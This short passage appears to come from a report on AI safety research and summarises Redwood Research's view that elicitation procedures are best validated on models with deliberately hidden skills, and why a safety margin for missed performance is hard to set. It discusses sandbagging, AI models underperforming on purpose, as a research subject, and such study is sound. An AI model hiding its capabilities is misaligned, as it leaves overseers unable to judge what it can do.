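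Redwood Research considers testing an elicitation procedure directly on models with hidden skills the best evidence that it works, especially if the models underperform for several different reasons. It also recommends a safety margin for the performance that elicitation misses. That margin is hard to set for the most capable models, because in a test on hidden skills, researchers can compare the recovered score only with the best performance they already know how to produce.
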